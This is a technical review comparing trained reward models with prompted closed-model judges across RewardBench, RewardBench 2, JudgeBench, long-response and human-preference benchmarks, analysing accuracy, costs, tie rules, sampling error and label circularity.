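In the table of main results, a cost of 1.0 is the price of four GPT-5.4 calls, one for each response. The margin of error is about two points, except for escalation, where it is about four because it was tested on only about 340 items.

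| Method | Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One rating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 1.1 |
| One rating, criteria | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight ratings | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight ratings, calibration | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight ratings, criteria | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight ratings, criteria | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 5.4 |
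| Eight ratings, criteria | GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Eight ratings, criteria | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| Eight ratings | GPT-5.4 nano | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Escalation | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 6.1 |
| All four combined | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 | 82.6% | 6.8 |

Repeated scoring brought the largest gain, 9.8 points for GPT-5.4. Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the API charges for the prompt once. Three ratings were enough for about two thirds of the gain, bringing GPT-5.4 to 78.4%. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising from 64.8% to 79.2% and nano from 52.3% to 71.4%. With eight ratings, nano came within a point of the full model with one rating, at less than half the price.

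Adding the criteria cost almost nothing and raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with a single rating by 3.0 points. The largest gains were in mathematics (12 points) and safety (3.3 points). With the mathematics criterion, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in that domain fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one rating and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. There are only 183 mathematics items, but a drop of almost 14 points is too large for chance alone to explain. The wording may suit one company's models better than another's.

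Calibration improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points with a single rating but had no measurable effect with eight. An example from a different domain worked about as well as one from the same domain, which suggests that the example only helped the judge use the scale more consistently. Escalation failed because variation in the ratings was a weak sign of error. When a wrong judgment was paired with a right one, the wrong one had more variation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the scores of only some of the four responses also rarely changed the winner.

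Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 with the improvements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a single rating. When the model was kept the same, using criteria and eight ratings together added 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 11.1 for Sonnet.

Counting ties as failures also enlarges the gain. Averaging eight ratings cut GPT-5.4's tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, and each broken tie could turn a certain failure into a success. RewardBench 2 would have given many of those ties half a point. In the extreme case, where every tie was between two responses and one was correct, this partial credit would raise the single-rating score to 81.9% and the eight-rating score to 83.8%, a gain of about 2 points. The real gain under RewardBench 2's rule must therefore be between 2 and 10 points, and any comparison of these accuracies with the public leaderboard has to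 account for the different tie rules.

Lail and Markham think repeated ratings reduce noise but do not improve the model's underlying judgment. The results at temperature 0 support this interpretation, since eight ratings still beat one, by 77.1% to 72.5%. Step-by-step reasoning might also make the ratings more consistent and reduce the benefit of repeating them, but they did not test this.

### Choices that tilt the comparison

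Malik and colleagues ran each prompted judge with both the ranking and the rating prompt and reported the better result, to give judges the best chance when there is no settled way to prompt them. Part of the gain from choosing the better result is due to chance. A score near 75% on RewardBench 2's 1,865 items has a standard error of about one point, so if the two prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the better result would be about half a point too high on average. Reward models get only one attempt at the test, but selection can favour them too. For each combination of base model and training data, Malik and colleagues listed the best of the reward models they had trained with different settings and random seeds.

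Domain-specific criteria give judges another advantage because they indicate the type of item being scored, which reward models aren't given. Benchmark items are already labeled by type, but a developer scoring new prompts would have to classify each one first.

API safety filters can lower a closed judge's score. Malik and colleagues note that providers' filters may have blocked some requests in the safety domain, which contains harmful prompts by design. If a filter blocked 45 of the 450 safety items and the benchmark counted them as errors, the judge could lose up to 10 points on safety and 1.7 on the six-domain average without having misjudged anything. Lail and Markham left out the items that Microsoft's Azure service refused, so the number of items scored differs slightly between methods. When they recalculated the main results on the 1,710 items that all methods had completed, no accuracy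 changed by more than 0.2 points. Leaving items out is fairer to the judge, but it hides that a developer would get no score for those prompts.

Closed models also change. Lail and Markham collected their data in a single run and warn that Azure can change the model version behind an API without notice. Yorke requested a dated version, which removes much of this uncertainty while the provider keeps that version available. After that, nobody outside the company can check the published score, whereas anyone who has downloaded a reward model's weights can rerun the test.

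## Which ranks responses more accurately on the standard benchmarks?

Trained reward models led on RewardBench in 2024. In June 2025, the best trained reward models and the best closed models were level on RewardBench 2, and a month later a new family of small reward models moved well ahead. Closed models from 2026 have made up much of that difference, but only when researchers ask them for several ratings and average them.

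### RewardBench in 2024

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response is better for a reason that somebody can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They took most of their 2,985 pairs from existing datasets, checked them by hand and grouped them into four main sections:

- **Chat (358 pairs)** sets a strong model's response against a much weaker one's, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the small open model Alpaca 7B. Some pairs are MT-Bench answers that GPT-4 had rated far apart, such as 10 and 1.
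- **Chat Hard (456 pairs)** includes 319 trick pairs from an earlier test of judges. In many of these, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different question.
- **Safety (740 pairs)** mostly rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests. In 250 pairs, however, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the refusal is the wrong choice.
- **Reasoning (1,431 pairs)** sets working code against the same code with a bug, and reference solutions to maths problems against a model's wrong ones.

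A fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of older test sets based largely on people's choices. It counts half as much as each of the others.

The best reward model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0. The best open-weight chat model prompted as a judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 75.4. ArmoRM was almost 14 points ahead even though it is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is about a ninth of the size.

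Closed judges came much closer. The paper's appendix lists their scores, but some have no result for Prior Sets, and including that section lowers most models' averages. The last column of this table therefore averages only the four main sections.

| Model | Type | Published score | Four main sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Trained reward model | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed judge | 88.1 | 88.1 |
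| GPT-4 (January 2024) | Closed judge | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Closed judge | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Closed judge | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed judge | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Open-weight judge | 75.4 | 76.1 |

ArmoRM thus leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 2.7 points, not 0.9. Even that lead is uncertain, because the appendix lists the same version of Gemini 1.5 Pro a second time, with a score of only 82.1 on the four sections. Lambert and colleagues do not explain the difference, most of which is in Chat Hard, where the two entries score 80.6 and 63.5.

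Almost every model did well on Chat. The GPT-4 models fell furthest behind on Reasoning, where they scored between 83 and 87, compared with 97.3 for ArmoRM. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of this section may contain accidental clues. For instance, a reference solution may differ from a model's attempt in style as well as correctness, and a reward model could learn to prefer the reference's style.

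Trained reward models then improved quickly on this benchmark. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an open reward model from late 2024, scored 95.1, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 86.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2. The top scores were so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best reward models.

### What RewardBench 2 contains

RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, is harder mainly because most items have three wrong responses instead of one. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues wanted the prompts to be independent of the tests developers use to evaluate finished chat models, so that shared questions could not explain any link between the two sets of scores. The 1,865 items fall into six domains, each with its own way of deciding which response is correct.

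| Domain | Items | The correct response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual error | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Code that checks the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models, then a manual check of every item |
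| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should not fulfil | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check of half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Is any one of several right answers | Written and checked by hand |

In the precise-instructions domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor response that obeys the constraint and a good one that does not.

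The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 items in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

### A near tie in June 2025

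The table gives the launch results for the seven highest-scoring models and four other closed judges.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Trained | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Trained | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
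| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Ai2's Llama 70B reward model | Trained | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Trained | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
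| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge | 71.2 | 76.1 | 35.9 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 67.7 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

Only 1.8 points separate the first model from the seventh. To see whether that is more than luck, treat the items in each domain as a random sample of possible items. If a model has accuracy p on n items, its squared standard error in that domain is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the six-domain average is then

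SE = (1/6) × √(sum over domains of p(1 − p)/n)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the term for precise instructions is 0.553 × 0.447 / 160, or about 0.0015. The six terms add up to about 0.0046 if we treat the Ties score as a simple accuracy. The square root is 0.068, and dividing it by six gives a standard error of 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points if their errors are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 3 points or more. The threshold is probably somewhat lower, because all models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. Even so, the order of the top seven models is very weak evidence of which is more accurate, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very probably behind the leaders.

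The equal weighting of domains also affects the ranking. If every item counts the same and Ties is left out, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 83.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.7. The best trained model and the best closed judge are still too close to separate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash as the best closed judge.

### Strengths and weaknesses by domain

The averages are similar, but scores on some tasks differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3 on precise instructions, while the trained reward models in the launch results scored between 35 and 45. It also led in maths, scoring 81.1 while the best of them scored about 70. Both tasks benefit from working through a response step by step, which a judge can do in its reply but a reward model cannot.

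However, models that can write out their reasoning do not always have this advantage. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9 on precise instructions, the same as two of the trained reward models, and GPT-4.1 scored below most of the leading reward models in maths. Among the closed judges, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were clearly ahead on precise instructions.

Trained reward models did best on focus and safety. Several scored above 93 on focus, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 77. On safety, the leading public reward models scored 94 to 97, and the closed models scored at most 91. Ai2's 70B reward model was an exception, scoring about the same as the closed models in both domains.

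The safety result may be weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Each item has one response that rightly declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get nearly every item right. The first RewardBench included harmless prompts to catch this behaviour, but the safety domain of RewardBench 2 has no such check.

Some newer or larger closed models judged less accurately than older or smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.2 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it scored 18.5 points lower on precise instructions and 16.1 lower on focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.5 points below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash overall and almost 28 points below it in maths.

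A stronger model is unlikely to be that much worse at recognising a correct solution. The low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the prompt, a length limit or the code that parses the verdict, particularly since Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fifth in the revised paper. A closed judge's launch score can therefore be far below what the model can do.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) presented eight reward models from Skywork AI, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They are ordinary Bradley-Terry models, set apart by the amount of training data and the care taken in selecting it. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs. People checked a small part of these with search engines and other tools, language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. This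 left 26 million pairs for training.

The best version, which also used some discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2. That is 9.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash's launch score, far more than sampling error can explain.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, with reversed pairs | Trained | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |
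| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Trained | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B | Trained judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | Trained | 78.2 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |

The best Skywork model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six domains, although its small leads in maths and Ties could be chance. LMUnit, which checks responses against a list of specific requirements, had also outscored the closed judges shortly before. The starting model mattered a great deal. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Qwen3 8B scored almost 6 points lower than the one built on Llama 3.1 8B and at best matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

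Liu and colleagues also compared their models with closed models that reason at length before answering. They used JudgeBench, whose pairs test knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Model | Average | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 74.8 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
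| o3-mini, medium effort | 81.9 | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.2 | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, with reversed pairs | 83.4 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gained more than 11 points when allowed to reason for longer, almost all on reasoning and coding questions. The Skywork model still led by 12 points on knowledge questions. This seems natural, because longer reasoning helps a judge check an argument or trace a program but cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

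The overall winner depends on how the categories are combined. Liu and colleagues weighted all four equally, although knowledge has the most pairs and coding the fewest. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* points out that JudgeBench officially counts every pair equally, and measures 82% for the Skywork model that way. The JudgeBench leaderboard lists o3-mini at high effort at 80.9%, a difference of three or four verdicts across the benchmark's 350 pairs.

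### Closed models of late 2025 and 2026

Nandakishore (2026), an independent researcher, has since retested both approaches on the same items in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, fixing the rules before scoring any items. One rule was to use the open reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score among those with at most 8 billion parameters. In October 2026 that was still a Skywork-V2 model, more than a year after its release. On RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain, the Skywork model scored 87.6%, while the open-weight chat model Qwen3-32B, prompted to act as a judge, scored 73.2%. However, Qwen3-32B had only 64 tokens for its reply, which left little room for reasoning, and the study included no closed models.

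Lail and Markham's tests of GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models provide the chat-model results missing from the comparison. Their scores also exclude Ties and weight every item equally. The next table compares them with the earlier results on roughly the same scale. The 2025 figures are averages of the published domain scores, weighted by the number of items.

| Model and method | Type | Accuracy without Ties |
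|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, with reversed pairs | Trained | 91.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Trained | 89.2% |
| Skywork-V2 8B, Nandakishore's retest | Trained | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings with criteria | Closed judge | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings with criteria | Closed judge | 83.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Trained | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed judge | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed judge | 80.9% |
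| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed judge | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight judge | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one rating | Closed judge | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, one rating | Closed judge | 71.7% |

The best closed judge in this table is 2 to 5 points behind Skywork-V2. The true gap could be smaller, because Lail and Markham gave no credit for ties and switched off step-by-step reasoning, which had helped o3-mini so much on JudgeBench. It could also be larger, because the domain criteria gave their judges a hint that the reward models did not get.

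With a single rating, the 2026 models appear worse than the closed judges of 2025. The strict rule for ties probably explains much of this, and the 2025 judges also benefited from the better of two prompts.

Few other results cover recent closed models on these benchmarks. *RightDiff*, from November 2026, still uses GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its closed judges. So when a recent paper reports a large lead over "closed models", those models may be two years old.

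Related benchmarks suggest that newer closed models have improved, but unevenly. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests judgments of text and images, reports accuracies of 66% to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59% for GPT-4o and over 90% for people. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise faulty formal proofs. When the models assessed each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 66% over five kinds of error, GPT-5.2 45%, GPT-4o 41% and GPT-5.1 32%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 11% despite having come first on RewardBench 2, so a model that does well on one benchmark may still do badly at another kind of judging.

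### Long responses

Most reward-model benchmarks use responses of no more than a few hundred tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, March 2026) tests responses that average around 3,000 tokens. It covers open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Each item in the first four categories has one correct response and three wrong ones. Each reasoning item has only two responses, so chance accuracy there is 50%.

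| Model | Type | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3B | Trained | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed judge | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed judge | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Ai2's Llama 70B reward model | Trained | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| Ai2's Tülu 70B reward model | Trained | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed judge | 73.6 | 90.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Trained | 72.7 | 69.2 |
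| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Trained | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed judge | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | Closed judge | 60.9 | 73.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that trained reward models perform better overall, partly on the grounds that they fill most of the top places in the main table. But that table has 16 trained reward models and only six closed judges. Three of the judges rank in the top six, where scores lie within 1.3 points of one another. With about 1,600 items, the standard error of a single score is roughly 1.1 points, so the top entries in this table are also tied.

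The evidence is stronger that closed judges do better on reasoning. They averaged 77.6% on the reasoning pairs, compared with 70.3% for the trained models. Much of the difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored at least 10 points higher than every other model. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the judges' ability to reason in writing. The correct solutions in this category average over 6,000 tokens, and a reward model has to assess each one in a single pass.

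These scores come from asking each judge to pick the best response. When Gemini 2.5 Flash instead rated each response separately, and every tie counted as an error, its overall score fell from 73.6 to 40.8.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues studied how models miss errors in long texts. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted either false statements or harmful text at different points. The correct version of each response had a true or harmless passage in the same place, so the two versions differed in little else. They tested GPT-4o and an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on 7,200 such pairs.

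GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. The reward model's accuracy depended much less on length, but it was better at detecting errors towards the end, possibly because its score comes from the hidden state at the last token. Neither model is the best of its kind in 2026, so these results are more useful for understanding how the two approaches fail than for judging which is now better.

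### Were the reward models tuned to the benchmarks?

Developers of public reward models can check a leaderboard as often as they like and release the version of their model that scores best. If they do, a high score may reflect familiarity with the benchmark more than skill at ranking responses. Public reward models and closed judges both dropped about 20 points between the two versions of RewardBench, so the drop is weak evidence of such familiarity. Liu and colleagues' results for seven benchmarks allow a better test because five of the benchmarks are not versions of RewardBench. The last column averages those five.

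| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Trained | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Trained | 94.3 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| NVIDIA Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Trained | 93.9 | 76.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed judge | 84.2 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
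| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Trained | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o's score fell 21.8 points between the two versions of the benchmark, and INF-ORM's fell 18.6. Nobody had tuned GPT-4o to be a reward model, so the drop mostly reflects a harder test.

The lead of the three 2024 trained models over the closed judges was largely specific to the RewardBench family. They were 7 to 11 points ahead on RewardBench and 10 to 12 points ahead on RewardBench 2. On the other five benchmarks (last column), the best of them was level with the closed judges and the other two were behind.

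RewardBench 2 has new prompts, but three of its domains follow the design of sections in the first version, with Focus based on Chat Hard. A reward model that suited the old benchmark could therefore have an advantage on the new one. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues describe one widely used dataset, the Skywork preference mix, as curated to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks. They found it particularly helpful for Focus and Safety, the two domains in which public reward models did best.

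Tuning to RewardBench seems to have affected the order of the reward models as well. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a variant of the Skywork Gemma model with a modified training objective, scored higher than the Skywork model on RewardBench (95.0 to 94.3) but lower on RewardBench 2 (72.5 to 75.3). Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for reward models they had trained, which they take as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the first version.

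Skywork-V2 does not show the same pattern. It led GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 15 points on the five other benchmarks, which would be hard to achieve by fitting one test. However, all seven benchmarks were public before Liu and colleagues published their results, and their 40 million pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so some may overlap with test prompts. Nandakishore's retest confirms the model's high scores but cannot rule out overlap, because it used the same items.

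Long-form RewardBench is a useful check because it appeared after the model's release. The two Skywork-V2 models had no clear lead on it over closed judges from 2025. This weakens the case for a general advantage but does not refute it, since long responses are a different task. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version also look doubtful. Huang and colleagues list its RewardBench 2 score as 74.5, almost 10 points below the figure from Liu and colleagues. They also found it less accurate than the 3-billion-parameter version on long responses.

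### Closed models helped to make the labels

A benchmark could also favour closed judges if closed models decided which responses were correct. The factuality domain of RewardBench 2 is the clearest case. GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses for each item. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total.

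Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore answered every remaining item "correctly" during the benchmark's construction. If it judged consistently, it should score close to 100% on this domain. It scored 73.3%, and GPT-4o scored 56.8%, the lowest factuality result in the launch table. The benchmark used a prompt about general response quality rather than accuracy alone, which probably explains part of the gap. Random variation between replies may explain some of the rest.

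So the two models that made the labels gained no obvious advantage. Models related to them could still have benefited, because any mistake that both labeling models made became part of the answer key, and related models may make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which come from the same two companies as the labeling models, had the highest factuality scores among the closed judges at about 83%, while both Gemini models scored about 65%. But GPT-4.1 mini scored only 60.8%, so the company that made a judge can't fully explain its score.

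Trained reward models can benefit from the same circularity. GPT-4o also labelled the 270,000 pairs in Ai2's Tülu preference data. In Malik and colleagues' training runs, reward models trained on this data scored 9 to 13 points higher on factuality than those trained on the Skywork mix. The Tülu data may contain better examples of factual errors, but some of the gain could come from learning GPT-4o's standard of accuracy. If so, the benchmark's labels favour any model that has learned from GPT-4o's judgments, closed or not.

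Long-form RewardBench depends even more on closed models. Outside the reasoning category, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and rated the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response was better than the other three. Yet when GPT-4o judged with a general prompt, it had the lowest overall score of the 22 models in the main table.

This objection applies least to the labels for precise instructions, which come from code, and for maths, which people checked item by item. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat every trained reward model in both domains by about 10 points or more. The best Skywork-V2 model has since overtaken it on precise instructions, scoring 67.8 to Gemini's 55.3. In maths, the Skywork model scores 83.1 and Gemini 81.1, a difference of about four items out of 183.

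## Does the answer change when the standard is human taste?

Most labels in RewardBench 2 record whether a response is correct or does what the user asked. When labels instead record which response people liked, general-purpose reward models lose much of their advantage, and closed chat models often beat them. A small reward model trained on choices from the same website or forum can outperform both.

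Anyone can check a correctness label, for example by running code against its tests, but a preference label records which answer a person chose. That person may have chosen a wrong answer because it was clear and friendly, so a ranker can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

No ranker can match every preference label, because people who see the same two responses choose differently. In an extreme example from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), 22 annotators split 11 to 11 on a pair of summaries, so either choice matches only half of the labels. Citing papers from 2019 to 2023, *DMoERM* (2024) puts the consistency of human preference labels at 60% to 75% in general.

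A ranker can match a person's preference more often than two people agree. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular response in a pair. A ranker that always picks the more popular response matches a randomly chosen person with probability q, while two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.75, the ranker matches a person 75% of the time, but two people agree only 62.5% of the time.

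Real pairs differ in how evenly they divide people. Let d be the difference between the two shares, so that d is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. For a single pair,

agreement between two people = (1 + d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

The best possible accuracy is at least as high as the agreement rate, because d is never smaller than d². If people agree at an average rate of a over many pairs, the best possible accuracy is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It equals the lower value if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper value if every pair divides people in the same ratio. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 60% and 72% when agreement is 60%, and between 75% and 85% when agreement is 75%. This means a score of 70% on single votes can be close to the best possible.

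The limit also depends on how researchers turn choices into labels. In the example with q = 0.75, a majority of three people favours the more popular response 84% of the time. If the researchers keep only the pairs on which all three agree, the figure is 96%. A ranker that always picks the more popular response would therefore score 75% against one person's choices, 84% against majority labels and 96% against unanimous ones. Discussion has a similar effect. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After discussion, they agreed about 85% of the time, and the researchers discarded the cases still in dispute.

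A training experiment in *ResponseRank* (2025) may show such a limit. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model predicted held-out choices from the human preference dataset MultiPref with 71.2% accuracy after training on 60% of the data, and 70.9% after training on all of it. The extra data still raised the model's score on the first RewardBench from 65.2 to 74.6. Disagreement among annotators is a likely reason that accuracy on human choices stopped improving, though a stronger model might have reached a higher accuracy.

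### Votes from Chatbot Arena

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tests closed judges and trained reward models on labels of both human preference and correctness. One part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people comparing answers from 20 chat models. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote on answers from two anonymous models. Each pair has only one vote, so one person's quirks can decide a label. The other part uses existing tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following, where an answer key or a program determines which responses are correct.

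The table gives each judge's better result from two published prompts. Frick and colleagues left tied votes out of the accuracy figures.

| Ranker | Type | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Closed judge | 67.7% | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed judge | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | Trained | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed judge | 66.5% | 63% |
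| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | Closed judge | 66.1% | not listed |
| Athene-RM-8B | Trained | 64.6% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | 62.4% | 61% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Trained | 60.6% | 61% |
| Always the longer response | Simple rule | 59.8% | 46% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-4 340B | Trained | 59.3% | 61% |
| OffsetBias 8B | Trained | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Trained | 56.6% | 56% |

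On the human votes, GPT-4o scored about one point higher than the best trained reward model. Each score has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, so the top few entries are hard to separate. The prompt mattered more, since GPT-4o mini scored 3.7 points lower with its worse prompt. Most trained reward models were well behind, and five of the 13 did worse than always choosing the longer response.

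This reverses the order on the first RewardBench, where NVIDIA's reward model was about 5 points ahead of the same version of GPT-4o. On the Arena votes, it was 8 points behind. OffsetBias had the third-highest accuracy on correctness, but it predicted people's votes less well than response length alone did.

The judges' advantage was larger on maths questions, where GPT-4o matched 72.6% of votes and Athene-RM-70B 68.6%. Voters probably agree more when one answer is right, and a judge that works through the problem can identify it.

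These results are for models from 2024. Newer reward models may now outperform the judges of that time on human votes too. Liu and colleagues found Skywork-V2 well ahead of GPT-4o on average across the five further benchmarks, which include the Arena votes.

### Stories and other creative writing

Creative writing leaves little correctness to check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs. In each pair, the preferred story had clearly more upvotes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. Fein and colleagues also removed pairs until the preferred story was shorter as often as it was longer.

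They showed each pair to the prompted judges in both orders, and they trained small models on the older pairs.

| Ranker | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Trained reward model | 78% |
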